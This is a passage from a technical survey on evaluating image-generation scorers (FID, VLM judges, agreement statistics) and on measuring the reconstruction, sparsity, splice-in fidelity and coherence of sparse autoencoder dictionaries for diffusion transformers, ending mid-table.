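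Since the bias shrinks roughly as $a/n$ for some constant $a$, extrapolation can remove most of it. Suppose the true FID is 10 and $a=30{,}000$. A researcher splits 30,000 images into groups of 10,000 and 20,000, which give estimates of 13 and 11.5 on average. Doubling the larger group's estimate and subtracting the smaller group's gives $2\times11.5-13=10$, the true FID. This is a simple version of the FID∞ estimator. Chen and colleagues extended the idea to cancel further terms of the bias, and on ImageNet their second-order version needed 10,000 images to match the accuracy of FID∞ with 50,000.

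Kernel inception distance (KID) is a better choice for smaller samples. It compares the same Inception features using a cubic polynomial kernel, and *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026) explains that this avoids both the Gaussian assumption and the finite-sample bias. KID is still noisy when the sample is small, so it needs a confidence interval.

A better estimator cannot fix a poor choice of features. Inception-v3 learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, and this training rewards ignoring texture and sharpness. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that replacing Inception with CLIP or DINO does not solve this problem, because those encoders also favour content over appearance and average away local flaws. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites earlier evidence of the mismatch,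 a 2023 finding by Stein and colleagues that FID underrated diffusion models' faces compared with human judgement.

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that a better FID doesn't always mean better-looking images. Real ImageNet validation images have an FID of 1.68 against the training set. A generator tuned directly on FID reached 0.81, which would make it better than real photographs, but another of the paper's models produced better-looking images. Yang and colleagues propose dividing a model's Fréchet distance in each feature space by the distance for real validation images, then averaging the ratios over six encoders. On this measure, called FDr⁶, real images score 1.00 and their best generator scores 1.89. This fits their human study better than FID does, because people still preferred real images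 to the strongest generator tested. Yang and colleagues don't regard FDr⁶ as a replacement for human evaluation.

A scorer that works for one purpose can also be misleading for a closely related one. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 autoencoders and found almost no linear correlation between the FID of their reconstructions and the FID of diffusion models trained on their latents. Autoencoders whose reconstructions had better LPIPS scores tended to give worse generated images.

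### Classifiers, detectors and segmenters

A classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories, a detector finds objects and draws boxes around them, and a segmenter outlines them pixel by pixel. All three suit claims about presence, number and position, where similarity scores are weak. To score the color of a red dress, a researcher could segment the dress and measure the average hue inside the outline, which requires no judgement about language.

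Errors in detectors and colour classifiers come from their training data and from the outline drawn around each object. In *GenEval*'s original validation, its detector and colour classifier matched human judgments on 83% of images, while pairs of people agreed on 88%. The colour classifier made mistakes on objects with holes because the outline could include whatever was visible through the hole.

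These figures are from 2023 and no longer hold. The abstract of *GenEval 2* reports that GenEval has since drifted far from human judgement because its judge has stayed fixed while image models have changed. *EPIC* (2026) rechecked images that GenEval had failed and found some that appeared correct, including images failed for colour, counting or position, although an AI model, GPT-5.5, did the rechecking.

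Detectors can still be competitive when validated on current images. *NegT2IBench* (2026) compared a detector with several vision-language models on 600 human-labelled images. People agreed with 79.2% of the detector's passes, against 84.1% for the best vision-language model, but the detector wrongly rejected fewer good images than any of the vision-language models.

### Vision-language models as judges

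A vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about an image in words. The question "Is the dress red?" ties the colour to the object, which cosine similarity does poorly, and a researcher can ask separate questions about the face and the room. Researchers usually report how well a VLM agrees with people as a percentage or as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) found that GPT-4V already reached a kappa of 0.648 on recognising copyrighted characters.

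Results now depend heavily on the model and the question. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) tried four VLMs on the same 2,400 labelled outputs and got kappas of 0.81, 0.72, 0.62 and 0.47. The best was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. On scientific images, the two judges in *SciGen-Verifier* (2026) had kappas of 0.79 and 0.76 with experts, close to the experts' 0.83 with each other. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), the judge had to decide whether an unwanted concept was gone from the image, which is closer to an intervention test. The judge agreed with people on 91% of 120 images.

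VLMs are less reliable on small details. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that its VLM judge ranked images for relevance to the prompt about as people did (a rank correlation of 0.70) but was too lenient on unreadable text and glitches at the edges of objects. Strong interventions often cause these flaws, so a VLM may accept an edit that a person would reject. Making the VLM point to its evidence can help. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), doing so raised agreement with people from 68.4% to 91.5% on 117 questions that required such evidence.

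The wording of the question is another source of error. *NegT2IBench* found that verdicts changed with the phrasing, for example when the question contained a negation. An evaluator should choose the wording before looking at any results and use the same question for edited and control images.

### When the scorer has already made the choice

Suppose a researcher uses SigLIP 2 to find the feature that best matches "red dress", to pick the strength that gives the highest "red dress" score, and to report how much redder the dress became. This evaluation is circular because the first two steps favour anything SigLIP 2 mistakes for a red dress as well as actual red dresses, and the final score counts both. D-Scope (Xu et al.) uses SigLIP 2 for all three steps, though it also measures change outside the target region with LPIPS.

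New images remove the luck involved in choosing the best of many noisy scores, but SigLIP 2 will make the same systematic mistakes on them as on the old ones, so finding those mistakes requires a different scorer.

Yang and colleagues showed how large the effect can become by tuning copies of one generator to reduce the Fréchet distance in a single feature space, then measuring each copy in several spaces. Each number is the copy's Fréchet distance divided by that of real validation images, so 1.00 matches the real images and lower is better.

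| Generator | Inception | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 | CLIP (never used for tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.98 | 10.13 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Tuned on Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| Tuned on DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| Tuned on SigLIP 2 | 4.60 | 4.27 | 3.61 | 10.84 |

Tuning the generator on SigLIP 2 made it 8.6 times better as measured by SigLIP 2, but only 2.1 times better as measured by CLIP. The improvement was real, but the scorer used for tuning greatly exaggerated it. In a deliberate stress test on Inception-based scores, images with unnatural colours and obvious artifacts still had a respectable FID of 2.09. Choosing among ten steering strengths exploits a scorer's flaws far less than training against it does, so the exaggeration in a steering experiment should be smaller, but measuring it requires a second scorer.

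The second scorer has to be unrelated to the one that made the choice. Across 32 systems in *What Comes Next?* (2026), average DreamSim distance and average CLIP similarity correlated at −0.982, so for comparing systems, one adds almost nothing to the other. DreamSim's default version includes CLIP among its encoders. Many VLMs also take their image encoder from CLIP or SigLIP, so a VLM judge may miss the same things as a similarity score. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) adds a judge from another model family, InternVL3.5, which answers the same questions as the benchmark's official Qwen judge. For the red dress, the average hue inside the outline would be a better check than a similarity score or a VLM judge, because it doesn't depend on a learned concept of "red".

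### Checking a scorer against people

Published agreement figures come from other images and other questions, so a researcher needs to validate the scorer on her own images and questions. Human raters are the reference, but they also make mistakes and disagree with each other. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), different people's overall scores had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with each other, so the best automatic metric's correlation of 0.31 is less bad than it seems.

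Averaging several raters helps. If one rater has reliability $\rho$, the mean of $k$ raters has reliability

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

*Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) reports 0.784 for one rater and 0.978 for the mean of twelve, as the formula predicts. Three raters would be enough to reach 0.92.

The raters must not know which images are edited. The researcher mixes edited and control images in random order, hides the condition, the edit strength and the scorer's output, and has each person answer alone. In a similar procedure, *MDMR-Bench* (2026) had five annotators answer yes or no without knowing which model had made the image, and took the majority answer.

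She also fixes the possible answers in advance, such as "red", "another colour" and "no recognisable dress". Without the last option, raters have to choose a colour label even for a ruined image, and a destroyed dress may count as a successful removal of red. Mazur and colleagues also had their raters work blind with a fixed set of labels, and agreement between pairs of raters ranged from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.80.

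For the comparison with the scorer, suppose she reduces the answers to "red" and "not red" and has 300 images:

| | Scorer: red | Scorer: not red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: red | 230 | 10 | 240 |
| People: not red | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 250 | 50 | 300 |

They agree on 270 images, or 90%. But people chose "red" for 80% of the images and the scorer for 83.3%, so two raters who answered at random with these frequencies would agree on $0.8\times0.833+0.2\times0.167=70\%$. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the scorer achieved:

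$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.70}{1-0.70}\approx0.67,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. An approximate standard error is $\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/n}\,/(1-p_e)=0.058$, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.78. If the images share prompts, she should bootstrap over prompts instead.

Most of the agreement between an automatic judge and people can be due to chance. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a judge and the human majority agreed on 64.1% of decisions about whether to accept a piece of visual evidence, but kappa was only 0.124, which implies that chance alone would have given 59%. The best judge in *MDMR-Bench* had about the same chance level but reached 85.3% agreement, with a kappa of 0.642. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If 97% of the images showed red dresses, a few disagreements could bring kappa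 close to zero, so the validation set needs plenty of images without red dresses.

She should also report the scorer's false positive and false negative rates separately, since they determine how it distorts an effect. In the example, it labels 95.8% of red dresses as red, but also 33.3% of the others. If an intervention lowers the true share of red dresses from 60% to 20%, the scorer will measure a fall from 70.8% to 45.8%, which is 25 percentage points instead of 40.

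This calculation assumes that the scorer makes errors at the same rates with and without the intervention. If strong steering leaves blotches that the scorer classifies as red cloth, the scores will show an effect where people see none. The error rates therefore need to be measured separately on edited and unedited images, with enough of each to tell whether the rates differ.

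## Measuring how well a dictionary reconstructs activations

Any part of an activation that an SAE loses will be missing from every explanation built on its features. A researcher can measure this loss by comparing the reconstructions with the original activations, or by putting the reconstructions into the model and seeing how much its output changes. The first method is quicker and nearly every paper reports it, but it is easy to score well on.

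### Normalised error and explained variance

Squared error means little by itself, because doubling all the activations quadruples it. The normalised error divides it by the variance of the activations:

$$\mathrm{nMSE}=\frac{\mathbb E\,\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\mathrm{Var}(x_j)}.$$

The averages are over tokens, and $D$ is the number of channels (entries) in the activation $x$. The denominator is the error from always outputting the mean activation vector, which is the best constant output. An nMSE of 0 means there is no error, and an nMSE of 1 is no better than ignoring the input. Mazur and colleagues train their transcoders to minimize nMSE plus a penalty for active features.

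Explained variance (EV) is one minus the variance of the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. EV equals $1-\mathrm{nMSE}$ if the variances are taken channel by channel and the error averages zero in every channel.

The trouble starts when a paper takes the variance differently. Xu and colleagues put the numbers from all tokens and all channels into one pool and compute a single variance. Differences between the channels' means then count as variance to explain, and an SAE can explain them with its bias alone. Suppose an activation has 1,152 channels of variance 1, and one channel has mean 100 while the rest have mean 0. The pooled variance is

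$$1+\frac{100^2}{1152}-\Big(\frac{100}{1152}\Big)^2\approx 9.67.$$

An SAE that outputs the mean vector for every token, with no active features, has a reconstruction error with variance 1. Its pooled EV is $1-1/9.67\approx0.90$, but its EV is 0 when computed channel by channel.

To correct for this, the researcher can compute the pooled EV of the mean vector, $\mathrm{EV}_0$, and report

$$\frac{\mathrm{EV}-\mathrm{EV}_0}{1-\mathrm{EV}_0}.$$

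In the example, an SAE with a pooled EV of 0.95 gets a corrected score of about 0.52.

Cosine similarity has the same weakness. The mean vector in the example has a cosine of about 0.95 with a typical activation, because the one large channel dominates both. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines between 0.968 and 0.972 on training data for its SAEs on PixArt. Those values may well reflect accurate reconstruction, but without the mean vector's cosine for comparison, we can't tell how much the features contribute to the score.

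Shabalin and colleagues evaluate reconstructions on FLUX with the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the same idea as nMSE, and a measure they call "variance explained", which is built from squared correlations between activations and reconstructions. Correlation ignores scale, so a reconstruction that is half of every activation has a squared correlation of 1, although its EV is 0.75. Values of "variance explained" from different papers may therefore not be comparable unless the formulas match.

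### One number per timestep, in the original coordinates

Pooling over timesteps hides failures at the steps where activations are small. Suppose the variance is 1 at the first step and 100 at the last, which is roughly the growth in FLUX. An SAE with an EV of 0.20 at the first step and 0.95 at the last leaves an error of $0.8+5=5.8$ out of a total variance of 101, for a combined EV of 0.94. A researcher who reads only the combined number won't notice that the dictionary reconstructs activations poorly at the first step, which may be the step that determines where the dress goes. Plotting EV against timestep, with the mean vector computed separately at each step, would show the failure.

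Yeung and colleagues plot EV this way, and their SAE trades some EV on the activations for more on the changes between timesteps. Conditioning the dictionary on the timestep can also improve reconstruction a lot. Mazur and colleagues scale and shift each transcoder's input according to the timestep. Without this, their text-token transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

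EV also depends on the coordinates in which it is measured. Many researchers rescale activations before training, and an error that is small in the rescaled space can be large in the original one. Whitening, for example, rotates the activations onto their principal components and gives every component the same variance. If 30 of 1,152 components hold 60% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs only those 30 has an EV of 0.60 in the original space and 0.026 in the whitened one. Reports should always include EV in the original space because that is the space the model uses. Xu and colleagues list both values for most of their dictionaries.

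Reconstruction error must be measured on images the dictionary wasn't trained on. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues' (2025) best SAE had a squared error of 0.0025 on its training data and 0.0102, about four times as much, on 500 held-out prompt-image pairs from the same collection. In an earlier version of the paper, they called their reconstruction results state of the art, citing an error about as small as the one on the training data.

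EV can drop further on new kinds of prompts. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in language models in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. Unfamiliar inputs rotate the subspace where activations are largest away from the one the dictionary learned, and the extra error is bounded above and below by constant multiples of the squared distance between the two subspaces. An SAE trained on photographs may therefore reconstruct watercolours badly. A researcher can check this by computing EV separately for each kind of prompt she intends to study.

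### Counting active features

An SAE can always reduce its error by using more features. L0, the mean number of features active on a token, measures how many it uses. If $z_{ni}$ is the activation of feature $i$ on token $n$, then

$$L_0=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[z_{ni}>0]$$

for $N$ tokens and a dictionary of $M$ features.

To compare types of dictionary, researchers train several SAEs of each type at different levels of sparsity, plot each SAE's error against its L0 to get a sparsity-error curve, and check which type has the lower error at the same L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of evaluations for language-model SAEs, recommends covering L0 values from 20 to 200. Mazur and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs of the same architecture in this way at three FLUX blocks, and the transcoders matched or slightly beat the SAEs.

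A single point on the curve is hard to interpret. For example, Huang and colleagues' default setting is "5% sparsity" in a dictionary of 73,728 features. If this means that 5% of the features are active, the dictionary describes each token's activation, which has 1,152 numbers, with almost 3,700 features. Accurate reconstruction is unsurprising with that many features, and the explanation is hardly simpler than the activation itself.

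Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1 by giving each activation its own feature. Such an SAE would memorise the data without explaining any of it.

L0 doesn't show whether the same few features are active on every token. A separate measure, utilisation, is the share of dictionary features that are active at least once within a stated number of tokens. Xu and colleagues count a feature as used if it was active somewhere in the last 256,000 training tokens, which is equivalent to 250 images in SANA-Sprint or about 62 in Nitro-1-PixArt. A feature for violins could easily stay inactive for that long, so low utilisation over a short window can mean rare features as well as dead ones.

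Evidence coverage is a stricter test, because a person needs enough examples of a feature to interpret it. Xu and colleagues require a feature to be active on at least 64 of 1,000 images (6.4%). In one of their Nitro dictionaries, 52.2% of sampled features passed. When they searched 10,000 images, where 64 is only 0.64%, 98.7% of the whole dictionary passed. Because the result depends heavily on the number of images searched, a coverage figure is incomplete without both that number and the number required.

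### The survey of 150 dictionaries

The survey by Xu and colleagues is the best evidence on how these measures relate in diffusion transformers. Xu and colleagues trained one SAE for every combination of two one-step models (SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt), five layers (2, 8, 14, 20 and 26), three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the input. Every dictionary has 18,432 features, 16 times the activation width, and was trained on about 410 million tokens.

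The three types differ in how they keep activations sparse. L1 SAEs penalise the sum of the activations, TopK SAEs keep the 64 largest, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set anything below it to zero. Xu and colleagues tuned the L1 and JumpReLU penalties in short trial runs to get an L0 between 64 and 100, but after full training L0 ranged from 56 to 121 for L1 and from 51 to 226 for JumpReLU. Comparing the types therefore requires checking the L0 column as well.

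| Model, layer | SAE | EV | L0 | Utilisation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro, 2 | TopK, uncentred | 0.9997 | 64.0 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Nitro, 2 | TopK, mean-centred | 0.9997 | 64.0 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| SANA-Sprint, 20 | L1, uncentred | 0.8660 | 90.9 | 23.7% | 20.7% |
| SANA-Sprint, 20 | L1, mean-centred | 0.8637 | 79.8 | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| SANA-Sprint, 26 | JumpReLU, mean-centred | 0.9271 | 222.2 | 5.6% | 4.9% |
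| SANA-Sprint, 26 | TopK, mean-centred | 0.8537 | 64.0 | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The dictionary in the first row reconstructs almost perfectly with about 276 of its 18,432 features. So few features may be enough because, at layer 2, a one-step model has done little more than embed pure noise and add each patch's position. The EV is also pooled, so some of it may come from channel means. Only one of the 184 features that Xu and colleagues sampled was active on enough images.

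In all 30 matched pairs in the survey, layer 26 had lower EV and higher utilisation than layer 2. Its coverage was also higher in 29 pairs and equal in the other. Selecting between the two layers by EV would therefore mean choosing layer 2, which had less to interpret.

The last two rows show how EV alone can mislead when comparing types of SAE. JumpReLU has a much higher EV, but it uses 3.5 times as many features per token and draws them from a small part of the dictionary. Xu and colleagues trained each dictionary only once, so small differences between rows could be due to chance, but the gap between 5% and nearly 100% coverage probably isn't.

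The simplest improvement in the survey is centring, which changes the starting value of the bias $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ that an SAE subtracts from each activation before encoding it. Most SAEs in the survey start this bias at zero, but centred ones start it at the mean activation or the geometric median, which is less sensitive to extreme values. Centring raised utilisation in every matched comparison. For the L1 SAE at SANA-Sprint's layer 20, it raised coverage from 20.7% to 98.9%, while EV barely changed and L0 fell.

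Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute dead features of this kind to activation outliers. The earlier example with one channel of mean 100 shows how this can happen. Before training, a feature's encoder direction is roughly a random unit vector, so its weight on the large channel is typically about $1/\sqrt{1152}\approx0.029$, and that channel shifts the feature's input by about 2.9 in either direction. The remaining channels vary the input with a standard deviation of only 1. A feature shifted by −2.9 is active on about 0.2% of tokens, and one shifted by twice as much is almost never active. An inactive feature gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so training can't make it active again. Subtracting the mean from the activations removes the shift.

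In ESM3, a model of protein sequences, Simon and colleagues found that about 75% of features were dead by the end of ordinary training, but almost none were with centring. A common remedy, an auxiliary loss that trains dead features on the remaining error, still left about 25% dead. In the example, rescaling every activation by the same number doesn't help, because it shrinks the shift and the variation equally. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that dividing by a single scale left utilisation at 22.0% for the L1 SAE at layer 20 of SANA-Sprint.

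Centring does not always produce high coverage. At the Nitro layer in the second row of the table, an L1 SAE centred on the geometric median reached 12.5% coverage, while neither centred TopK SAE exceeded 0.5%. Across both models and all layers, median coverage was 6.0% for mean-centred JumpReLU SAEs and 75.3% for mean-centred TopK SAEs.

Shabalin and colleagues had run into the same problem on FLUX. Their first SAEs explained over 60% of the variance, but more than 99% of the features were dead, leaving fewer than 1,000 alive. An auxiliary loss for dead features didn't fix this. When they whitened the activations first, the share of dead features fell below 30%. Standardising each channel worked about as well, which suggests that the rotation onto principal components wasn't essential.

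### Better reconstruction, better features?

The published curves compare dictionaries on error and L0, but a dictionary with a better curve may not have better features. Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 language-model SAEs of seven types on eight evaluations, which cover reconstruction, how well features match known concepts, how well a language model can explain them, and how well one concept can be edited without affecting others. SAEs with better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably score better on the other measures.

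Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good sparsity-error curve is "necessary but not sufficient". Their clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones must reconstruct the activations without the larger ones. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than competing SAEs but did best on five of the eight evaluations at L0 values between 40 and 200.

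In feature absorption, pressure for sparsity distorts a dictionary's features. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for fabric and another for red fabric, so a patch of red cloth activates both. The SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the fabric direction into the "red fabric" feature and leaving the "fabric" feature inactive on red cloth. Reconstruction is as good as before and L0 is lower, so the sparsity-error curve improves. But the "fabric" feature now represents only fabric that isn't red, so a researcher who edits it will find that red dresses don't change.

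Another reason is that a feature can matter to a user while contributing almost nothing to EV. Suppose "red fabric" is active on 1% of tokens, with an activation of 2 and a decoder direction of length 1. Its mean squared contribution is $0.01\times2^2=0.04$. If the activation vector has 1,152 channels, each with variance 1, that is 0.0035% of the total variance. Even an SAE with an EV of 0.9997, computed channel by channel, could have lost eight features like this one.

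These results come from language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) argues that the downstream scores need an audit before anyone trusts the rankings, and it checks six SAEBench evaluations on a synthetic model with about 16,000 known features. For diffusion transformers, Xu and colleagues' steering results suggest that coverage matters mainly when it is low. Centring improved the average steering gain in 22 of 24 comparisons for L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, but not consistently for TopK SAEs, which already had more than 10,000 usable features each.

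### Putting the reconstruction into the model

In a splice-in test, the researcher runs the model up to the layer she recorded, replaces each activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat x$, and runs the rest of the model. This weights errors by their effect on the output instead of by their size. She should first splice in the original activations, because if the output changes, the code has a bug.

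The cheapest version measures the denoising loss, the squared error of the predicted noise. She adds noise to a set of images and runs the model three times on the same noisy latents: normally, with the reconstruction spliced in, and with the activation ablated, meaning replaced by something uninformative. The share of the loss recovered is

$$\frac{\mathcal L_{\text{ablated}}-\mathcal L_{\text{spliced}}}{\mathcal L_{\text{ablated}}-\mathcal L_{\text{original}}}.$$

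With an original loss of 0.150, an ablated loss of 0.250 and a spliced loss of 0.160, the SAE recovers $0.090/0.100=0.90$.

The choice of ablation can change this result a lot. Karvonen and colleagues replace the activation with zeros, which is standard for language models. In a residual stream, this erases the output of all earlier layers and may ruin the prediction. The noise has variance 1, so a model that always predicts zero has a loss of 1.000. If that is the ablated loss, the same SAE recovers 0.99. Replacing each activation with the mean vector for its timestep gives a stricter baseline. She should also report the three losses separately for each timestep, because the noise is much harder to predict when the latent is nearly clean than when it is nearly all noise.

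Loss can also hide a change in the prediction. Let $\hat\epsilon$ be the model's original prediction and $\delta$ the change that splicing causes. Averaged over the numbers in the latent,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{spliced}}-\mathcal L_{\text{original}}=\mathbb E[\delta^2]+2\,\mathbb E\big[(\hat\epsilon-\epsilon)\,\delta\big].$$

If the original model made the best possible prediction from the noisy latent, the last term would be zero, and the rise of 0.010 in the example would mean a typical change of $\sqrt{0.010}=0.1$ in each predicted number. But real models make errors, and if $\delta$ corrects some of them, the last term is negative and the loss can fall. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which runs splice-in tests on diffusion models that generate text, found such drops in shallow layers. An SAE that lowers the loss has still changed what the model computes, so it hasn't reproduced the activation faithfully.

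Directly measuring $\delta$ avoids this problem. It doesn't require knowing the true noise, and it works for one-step models such as SANA-Sprint, for which the ordinary denoising loss poorly measures what the model was built to do. A useful control is to add a random vector of the same length as the reconstruction error. If the SAE's error changes the output more than the random vector does, the SAE has lost something the model uses.

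### How guidance magnifies the error

A small $\delta$ can become a large one under guidance. Written with the scale $s=1+w$, guidance combines the conditional and unconditional predictions as $s\,\epsilon_c-(s-1)\,\epsilon_u$. Suppose splicing changes each by an error of typical size $\sigma$, and the two errors have correlation $r$. The guided prediction then has an error of size

$$\sigma\sqrt{s^2+(s-1)^2-2r\,s(s-1)}.$$

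If the errors are independent ($r=0$), the factor is $\sqrt{s^2+(s-1)^2}$. At $s=7.5$, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, this is $\sqrt{56.25+42.25}\approx9.9$. An error of 0.1 per prediction becomes 0.99, about as large as the noise the model is trained to predict.

Identical errors ($r=1$), like identical edits to both passes, aren't magnified. The true factor probably lies in between, because both predictions start from the same noisy latent. At $r=0.9$ the factor is 3.3. The researcher can measure $r$ from the same runs that give $\delta$. Splicing into the conditional pass alone always multiplies the error by $s$, here 7.5, so splicing into both passes is better when the errors are strongly correlated. A splice-in test without guidance is weak evidence about a model that people use with guidance.

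### Comparing the finished images

The last version of the test generates whole images with the SAE's reconstruction replacing the original activations at every step, using the same prompts and noise as the original images. Each step's error changes the latent that the next step receives, so errors can build up in ways that a single-step test misses. LPIPS or DreamSim can then measure the distance between each image and its original. To interpret that distance, an evaluator also needs the distance between two ordinary images generated from the same prompt with different noise. If the image made with reconstructions is that far from its original, the SAE hasn't preserved the particular picture, though the image may still be good.

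Huang and colleagues ran the splice-in test on several models and compared FID with scores for how well the images follow their prompts. The prompts combine objects with attributes such as colour, and the "complex" ones combine several requirements.

| Model | Spliced in | FID (lower is better) | Colour score | Complex-prompt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt | Nothing | 7.30 | 0.688 | 0.412 |
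| PixArt | TIDE at block 28 | 7.34 | 0.672 | 0.349 |
| PixArt | TIDE at block 10 | 8.92 | 0.607 | 0.244 |
| PixArt | TIDE at block 4 | 10.49 | 0.495 | 0.141 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | Nothing | 10.09 | 0.612 | 0.401 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | TIDE | 10.13 | 0.549 | 0.356 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | Plain SAE | 10.18 | 0.489 | 0.314 |

On FLUX, the plain SAE raised FID by less than 1% but lowered the colour score by 20%. As a set, the images still looked like normal FLUX output, but they matched their prompts less well. Huang and colleagues describe the alignment scores as close to the baseline or slightly improved, which understates TIDE's own drop from 0.612 to 0.549. For a researcher studying "red fabric", the colour score matters far more than FID.

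The PixArt rows also show why splice-in results from different layers are hard to compare. An error at block 4 passes through 24 more blocks, while an error at block 28 passes through none, so equally good SAEs would probably do more damage at earlier layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that deeper layers tolerate an SAE better, which may still be true. They also write that the penultimate block has the smallest rise in FID, although their table shows a smaller rise at the final block. They measured the denoising loss too, but show it only in a plot, and judge it comparable to the original model's.

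Few studies of diffusion transformers run the splice-in test. Shabalin and colleagues report reconstruction scores, automated interpretability scores and steering examples, but no splice-in results. The five measures in Xu and colleagues' dictionary survey don't include the test either, so we can't tell from the survey whether the 0.03% of variance missing from the reconstruction at Nitro's layer 2 affects the images.

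The test is especially important when an intervention uses the reconstruction in place of the original activation. When Mazur and colleagues rescale a feature, a transcoder replaces the original MLP, so the edited image can reflect the transcoder's error as well as the edit. The right control is an image generated with the transcoder in place and the feature unchanged. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a decoder direction to the original activation, which still contains whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

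## Testing whether a feature has one recognisable meaning

A dictionary can pass the splice-in test even if many of its features respond to several unrelated things. Before the researcher relies on the label "red fabric", she should check that the patches activating the feature have something in common. She can do this without labelled images by comparing the patches with one another, testing a written description of them on new images, or seeing whether a judge can tell them apart from other patches.

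### Coherence

Coherence is the mean similarity, in an independent image encoder, of the patches that activate a feature. Xu and colleagues find the feature's strongest token in each of 1,000 images, keep the 64 images with the highest values, and cut out a region of 4×4 tokens around each one. Taking one patch per image prevents a single picture full of red curtains from filling the list. The encoder DINOv3 turns patch $j$ of feature $i$ into a vector $e_{ij}$ of length 1, and coherence is the average cosine over all pairs:

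$$c_i=\frac{2}{J(J-1)}\sum_{j<k} e_{ij}^\top e_{ik}=\frac{J\,\|\bar e_i\|^2-1}{J-1},\qquad J=64.$$

The second form gives the same number from the mean vector $\bar e_i$, without computing the 2,016 pairs.

Coherence is an average, so it can't distinguish a feature with one broad meaning from a feature with two narrow ones. If half of a feature's 64 patches show red cloth and half show brick walls, with a similarity of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between them, the coherence is 0.30. It would be the same for 64 assorted red objects whose pairwise similarities are all 0.30. A histogram of the pairwise similarities would show the difference, because the mixed feature's histogram would have two peaks, at 0.1 and 0.5.

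A feature with low coherence may still have a clear meaning. In SDXL Turbo, a few-step U-Net model, Surkov and colleagues found a feature that is active on the right side of the image. Patches from the right side of many pictures need not look alike, so a feature like this could have low coherence.

Coherence should also be reported with evidence coverage, the share of features with enough activating images to be scored, because Xu and colleagues leave the other features out of a dictionary's average. Across both of their models and all five layers, mean-centred JumpReLU SAEs had a median coherence of 0.234, slightly above the 0.225 for mean-centred TopK SAEs. However, median coverage was 6.0% for JumpReLU and 75.3% for TopK. In a dictionary of 18,432 features, that means about 1,100 scored features for JumpReLU and 13,900 for TopK.

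Coherence scores for single dictionaries can be even more misleading. At layer 20 of Nitro-1-PixArt, one JumpReLU SAE had a coherence of 0.350, compared with 0.248 for the mean-centred TopK SAE, but the JumpReLU figure comes from only three of the 184 sampled features, while the TopK figure comes from 180. A fairer measure is the share of all sampled features that exceed a chosen coherence threshold, counting those with too few examples as failures.

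### Baselines for similarity

Xu and colleagues also computed coherence with SigLIP 2 on the same patches. At layer 2 of SANA-Sprint, 13 of the 15 dictionaries had features with enough examples. Their coverage ranged from 1.1% to 47.3%, but their SigLIP 2 coherence ranged only from 0.720 to 0.742. Their DINOv3 coherence ranged from 0.183 to 0.204. The patches are identical, so the difference between the SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 scores comes from the encoders.

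A coherence of 0.73 therefore means little until the researcher knows what randomly chosen patches would score, and Xu and colleagues' tables don't include that baseline. If $c_0$ is the coherence of random patches, she can report

$$\frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}.$$

With a $c_0$ of 0.70, the range from 0.720 to 0.742 becomes 0.07 to 0.14. With a $c_0$ of 0.73, some of the dictionaries would do no better than chance.

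The baseline similarity $c_0$ has to be measured separately for each model because patch sizes differ. In a 1,024-pixel image, 4×4 tokens cover 128×128 pixels in SANA-Sprint but only 64×64 in Nitro, and smaller patches may look more alike because they contain less. Two stricter baselines are also worth running. Random patches from the same positions show how much of the similarity comes from position. The 64 strongest patches along a random direction show how much comes from selecting top-ranked patches, since the top images along almost any direction will share something.

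Surkov and colleagues calculated a "specificity" score for each feature by taking the top 5% of the images that activate it, drawing ten at random, and averaging the CLIP similarity over all pairs. The low reference point is 0.57, the score for random images, and the high one is 0.89, the score for images generated from the same prompt. The last two columns show each score rescaled so that random images are 0 and same-prompt images are 1.

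| Block | SAE features | Neurons | SAE, rescaled | Neurons, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
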